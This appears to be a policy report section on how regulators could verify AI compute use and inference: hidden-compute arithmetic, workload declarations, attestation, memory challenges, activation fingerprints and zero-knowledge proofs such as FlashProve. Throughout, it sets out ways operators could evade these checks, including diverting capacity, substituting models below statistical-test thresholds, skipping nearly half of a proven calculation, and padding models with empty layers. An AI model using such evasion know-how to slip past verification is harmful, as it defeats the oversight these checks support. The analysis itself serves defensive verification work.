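Gloria Z, writing during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, gives an example of how little hidden computing it takes to matter. A data centre has 10,000 GPUs, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, so together they can do 10^19. Every GPU appears to be fully occupied with approved work, but the operator diverts 1% of the capacity, or 10^17 operations a second. The time needed to reach 10^24 operations, the "strict threshold" in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, is

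t = 10^24 / 10^17 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days. The same arithmetic gives the times for other hidden shares, and for the 10^25 operations of training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk:

| Hidden share | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 1% | 116 days | 3.2 years |
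| 10% | 12 days | 116 days |

A regulator would have to account for all but about 0.3% of this data centre's capacity to be sure that nobody there reaches 10^24 operations within a year. These figures assume that GPUs run at their rated speed. At 40% of that speed, the 116-day figure rises to 289 days.

The operator may also want the hidden capacity to run a model rather than train one. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter to process a token, so hardware performing 10^17 operations a second could in principle process about 700,000 tokens a second with the summariser's 70-billion-parameter model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, argues that current rules overlook this use. They count the operations used in training, although a developer can make a smaller model more capable by using more computation for each answer.

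### Accurate, policy-adherent and complete declarations

Proposals for AI treaties often borrow from nuclear safeguards, under which countries declare their facilities and materials to the International Atomic Energy Agency. In Gloria Z's version, an AI company declares its workloads. One entry might state that a given server used model M on data X to produce output Y at a given time, with hashes in place of the data and output. A regulator then has to establish three things about the declarations.

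The operator's declarations have to be accurate. An operator could name the wrong model, or hide other work by overstating how much computing a job needed. If a job's GPUs really reach 40% of their rated speed and the operator declares 30%, the declared work takes only three quarters of the time, leaving a quarter free for hidden work.

The declarations also have to be policy-adherent, meaning detailed enough to show that each workload used an approved model with the required safeguards. Attestation helps with both requirements because measured code can write the declarations itself. For example, the summariser's gateway could add a signed count of its requests to a transparency log every hour.

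Finally, the declarations have to be complete. Attesting the declared workloads doesn't establish this, so the regulator also needs an upper bound on how much undeclared computing could be taking place, either on unlisted chips or during unreported time on listed ones.

### Accounting for the rest of the computing

Gloria Z goes through several kinds of evidence that could narrow the gap. They need very different access:

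| Method | Access the regulator needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attesting every chip | A list of all the chips, and inspections to confirm it | Chips that never reached the list |
| Compute accounting | Usage counts from measured software or the chip itself | Work hidden behind overstated jobs |
| Power and network records | Meters that the operator can't alter | A hidden share smaller than the meters' error |
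| Memory challenges | A fast connection to each GPU | Whatever the GPU does between challenges |
| Recomputing sampled work | The original inputs, a gateway on all traffic, and a machine with the same model | Work that never passes the gateway |

**Attesting every chip** makes a missing report evidence of a violation. The chips come from a small number of makers, so sales records could supply much of the list of chips that should report. But a confidential virtual machine's report doesn't cover other workloads on the same server. A regulator could instead ask for measured boot of the whole machine, with an approved hypervisor that starts only approved virtual machines. The TPM's wide coverage is an advantage here, though it is a drawback for a customer who wants to trust as little as possible.

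**Compute accounting** compares the work declared with the work the chips could have done. Suppose the summariser handles 1,000 contracts a day, each with 30,500 tokens of input and output. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes about 4.3 × 10^18 operations. A GPU that performs 10^15 operations a second could do 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, so the declared work uses only 5% of its capacity. The other 95% may be idle time, but the regulator needs evidence of that. Counters on the chip could record how busy it was, or stop it after a licensed number of operations. Gloria Z warns that detailed counters can leak secrets from a TEE, as researchers showed with the CounterSEVeillance attack.

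Another source of usage data is the engine's record of which parts of a model each request activates. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, this pattern can indicate whether the request involves coding, reasoning or something else. Ansari notes that engines already generate this data, but none of the major providers examined releases it.

**Power and network records** come from outside the chips, so a forged attestation report doesn't affect them. Training and inference draw power and exchange data in different patterns. Gloria Z is unsure how much detail the records can give, and a meter with a 2% error can't reveal hidden work that draws 1% of the power. Ansari reports that some training methods need so little communication between sites that each site's computing and network use can look like ordinary non-AI work. Nagaraj proves that monitoring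 has limits but doesn't give a figure for how large a change to a model's weights can escape notice, so a regulator would still need periodic inspections.

**Memory challenges** test whether a GPU holds the model it is supposed to be running. The regulator asks for a calculation that uses randomly chosen parts of the weights and allows very little time for the answer. Copying the summariser's weights to a B200 takes about 3 seconds even in ordinary mode, so a GPU that had replaced them with another model could not reload them within a 100-millisecond limit. But the weights leave about 43 GB of the B200's memory free, enough for a smaller hidden model, so the regulator would have to account for that space too.

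**Recomputing sampled work** checks whether the declarations are true. All traffic passes through a gateway that records hashes of the encrypted packets. The regulator picks some at random, and the operator has to show which declared job each belongs to and repeat the job in an attested machine that keeps the data private. If a fraction q of the declarations is false and the regulator checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one is

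1 − (1 − q)^k

If 1% of items are false, 300 checks find at least one false item about 95% of the time. The contract summariser is harder to check because of the promise to delete every contract. Either the law firm has to keep the contract and agree to its use in the check, or a measured program has to repeat the job before the contract is deleted.

An operator that cheats has to keep all these records consistent with each other, which is harder than falsifying one. But Gloria Z lists completeness among the problems with "no settled design", even for a data centre whose location and chips are known.

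### Fingerprints, reruns and statistical tests

A checker can also test the answers themselves, without any protected hardware. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, summarises the main methods.

TOPLOC, from 2025, fingerprints a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. The provider records the largest values from the model's last layer in a 258-byte code for every 32 tokens, or about 4 KB for a 500-token summary. The checker runs the prompt and the answer through its own copy of the model and compares the values. This is much faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens at once. The comparison allows for small rounding differences between GPUs.

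DiFR, also from 2025, can check a model's output by repeating its random choices. An engine normally picks each word at random from the model's probabilities, but a shared seed fixes those picks. A checker with the same weights, prompt and seed should get nearly the same words, with differences only where two words were almost equally likely. DiFR can also compare compressed activations. It separated 4-bit quantised models from the originals with an AUC above 0.999, which means that, given one sample from each, it ranks the quantised one as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time.

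Both methods need the weights and the full text that the model received. The contract summariser's weights and system prompt are public and the law firm has its own contract, so the firm could hire someone to check a few summaries each month if the operator supplied the fingerprints or seeds. Customers of a private model can't do this.

Statistical tests need only an ordinary customer account and a set of trustworthy sample answers. The tester collects many answers from the service and checks whether they follow the same distribution as the samples. According to Song, such tests fail if the provider substitutes another model in 20% of requests or fewer. A provider that switches to a cheaper model only at busy times could stay under that threshold. A mismatch doesn't show which layer of the service caused it.

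*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check a run without proving the whole calculation. The provider commits to all the run's activations with a hash tree, then reveals only the few that the checker selects, together with the weights that connect them. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the whole calculation, took 388 seconds. The newer method is faster because it gives a weaker guarantee, which relies on the assumption that different models produce distinguishable activations. Its proofs are also larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with zkLLM's 183 KB.

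### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the checker doesn't need to have the weights or trust a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them as a hash would. It then sends an answer with a proof that the committed weights produce that answer from the given prompt.

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype. Song describes it proving answers from a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could expose a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, and could help regulators check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

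Proving is still slow. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times the prefill time, the time an ordinary server takes to read in the prompt. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95 times.

*Sable* (2026), which presents a competing system, compares costs in picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter and token. Multiplying these by 70 billion parameters and 30,500 tokens gives a rough time for one contract summary:

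| System | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Estimated time for one summary | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, on an A100 GPU | 30.2 | 18 hours | Yes |
| FlashProve, on an H100 | 0.56 | 20 minutes | Yes |
| Sable, on a newer GPU | 0.48–0.75 | 17–27 minutes | No |

The estimates are optimistic. FlashProve's figure comes from 1,024-token prompts and counts only the parameters that each token uses. Comparing every token with every earlier one is a much larger share of the work in a 30,000-token contract. Sable's lack of secrecy hardly matters for an open-weight service like the summariser, because the weights are public and the firm already has the contract.

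### What FlashProve-Next changes

FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while commercial engines use floating-point numbers and round at every step. On long texts the two can produce different words, leaving an honest provider without a valid proof of its answer. Song's design records the engine's own calculations and accepts small rounding errors, so the provider can keep its usual software. The commitment covers the weights, the hidden system prompt and the sampling rules.

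It also checks random samples of the calculation instead of all of it. A dishonest provider could retry until the samples missed its cheating, so Song allows for 2^64 attempts and requires the total chance of success to stay below 2^−40. Each attempt must therefore have a chance of success below 2^−104. If half the calculation is wrong, each sample has a one-in-two chance of missing it, so 105 samples are enough. The design has three groups of checks, which brings the total to 315 samples.

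Under the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the calculation, or replace just under half of the words, in every answer and still pass. Song chose this limit because common ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a smaller model, affect nearly the whole calculation. Lowering the limit from a half to a tenth requires 2,073 samples and 6.6 times as much work for the proof.

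Song tested the system on Qwen3-0.6B with a lighter setting of 153 samples. Generating one answer took 5.5 seconds and proving it took about 570, or 103 times as long. Song suggests proving a random 1% of answers, so that proofs take about as much computation as serving customers. In another test with fewer samples, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected all 13 simulated cheats, including 4-bit weights, skipped layers and an altered system prompt. Song has not finished the mathematical argument that the fast version protects the provider's secrets.

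### The Hollow-LLM objection

Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, show that a valid proof for a private model says little about how large the model really is. Each part of a layer in a language model adds a correction to its input. In simplified form,

x_new = x + f(x)W

where x is the input, f(x) an intermediate result and W a matrix of weights. If W contains only zeros, then x_new = x and the layer does nothing. Suppose the summariser's operator announces a private model with 80 layers, 60 of them empty in this way. It can skip those 60 and do about a quarter of the work. The proof is still valid, because the committed weights really do give that answer. Gong and colleagues also make a model look wider than it is, and neither method requires any training.

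Their attack applies only to secret weights, since anyone can inspect public ones. It also saves the most computation when the provider proves few of its answers, as Song suggests, because producing a proof takes far more computation than running the empty layers. An attested root hash has the same weakness. A law firm that cares more about good summaries than the number of parameters can ask for an attested test score on the same weights, which a hollow model can get only by performing well on the test.

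### Model identity, memory and tools

These methods check only whether a prompt and a model produce a given answer, so they can't show that a service retains nothing. The provider can even read the contract while producing the proof.

If a checker reruns a request with only the declared inputs and gets a matching answer, undeclared data, such as an earlier customer's contract, probably played no part in the original answer. FlashProve-Next goes further by committing to the state of a conversation from one turn to the next.

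Proofs can also cover the tools that an agent used in a particular run. FlashProve-Next includes tool calls, though it can't show that a tool returned true information. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proves the record of an agent's whole run. For one coding-assistant task, generating the proof took 99.74 seconds and checking it took 0.28 seconds. Such a proof can show that the agent's recorded steps are correct, but not that the machine has no other tools or network connections.

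| Method | Which model answered | Memory | Tools and connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | Weak evidence; misses occasional substitution | None | None |
| Fingerprint or same-seed rerun | Strong, if the checker has the weights | Some evidence about influence, none about retention | None |
| FlashProve | Strong for the committed weights, using whole-number arithmetic | None about retention | None |
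| FlashProve-Next | Strong within its tolerance, including the hidden prompt | Covers conversation state, not stored copies | Covers recorded tool calls |
| zkAgent | Part of the proven run | None about retention | Covers the recorded run |
| TEE attestation | Strong, if the measurements cover the weights | Can support a no-retention claim | Can support claims of absence |

An operator that claims "no memory" and "no tools" therefore still needs attested code that reviewers have read. For model identity, the two approaches work well together, because a sample of reruns on other machines could expose a substituted model even if someone had forged the hardware's report.

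### Readiness for regulatory use

Ansari's September 2026 survey rates 20 methods of governing deployed AI by how soon regulators could require them. It rates 15 as deployable now, including token counts and access controls. It puts TEE-based attestation of inference two to three years away ("near-term"), because the hardware was on sale but the main providers had not built it into their products. It puts zero-knowledge proofs roughly five to ten years away ("require R&D") and rates power monitoring of individual requests as speculative.

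These ratings measure whether a method has a commercial basis, not whether it would stop a determined cheat. Ansari finds no method adequate against a state that runs the AI service itself. TEE attestation is one of only three methods that offer partial protection in that case, and known attacks on its hardware are a reason to treat that assessment cautiously.

Some of the evidence behind the ratings is out of date. The survey describes proofs of inference as demonstrations on small models. FlashProve has since proved inference on a very large model, although its cost still supports the rating. The survey also relies on documents from May 2026 and covers only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. It leaves out Apple and Meta, which already run attested inference for consumers. Google also has such a consumer service, but *OpenPcc* finds its guarantees hard to verify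 because the software is closed and outsiders can't inspect even the binaries.

Since then, on 25 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that a small group of customers was testing a feature called Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the feature processes encrypted prompts in "attested confidential environments". A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), adds that the product is at the alpha stage and has no published price. This early test is not the production use that Ansari's top rating requires, but it suggests that the estimate of two to three years may be too long.

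OpenAI pairs the feature with automated safety checks. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer shares more. This matters to regulators because a provider can look for misuse without its staff reading prompts.

In September Anthropic announced an enterprise service called EFS. According to 凤凰网, EFS stores data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's keys, and sends safety alerts straight to the customer. Storing data this way gives customers control over it but is not evidence of which code processed it.

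A regulator could ask OpenAI for the attestation evidence from every machine in its Private Inference test. Since only a small group of customers takes part, that evidence would leave out most of the company's computing.
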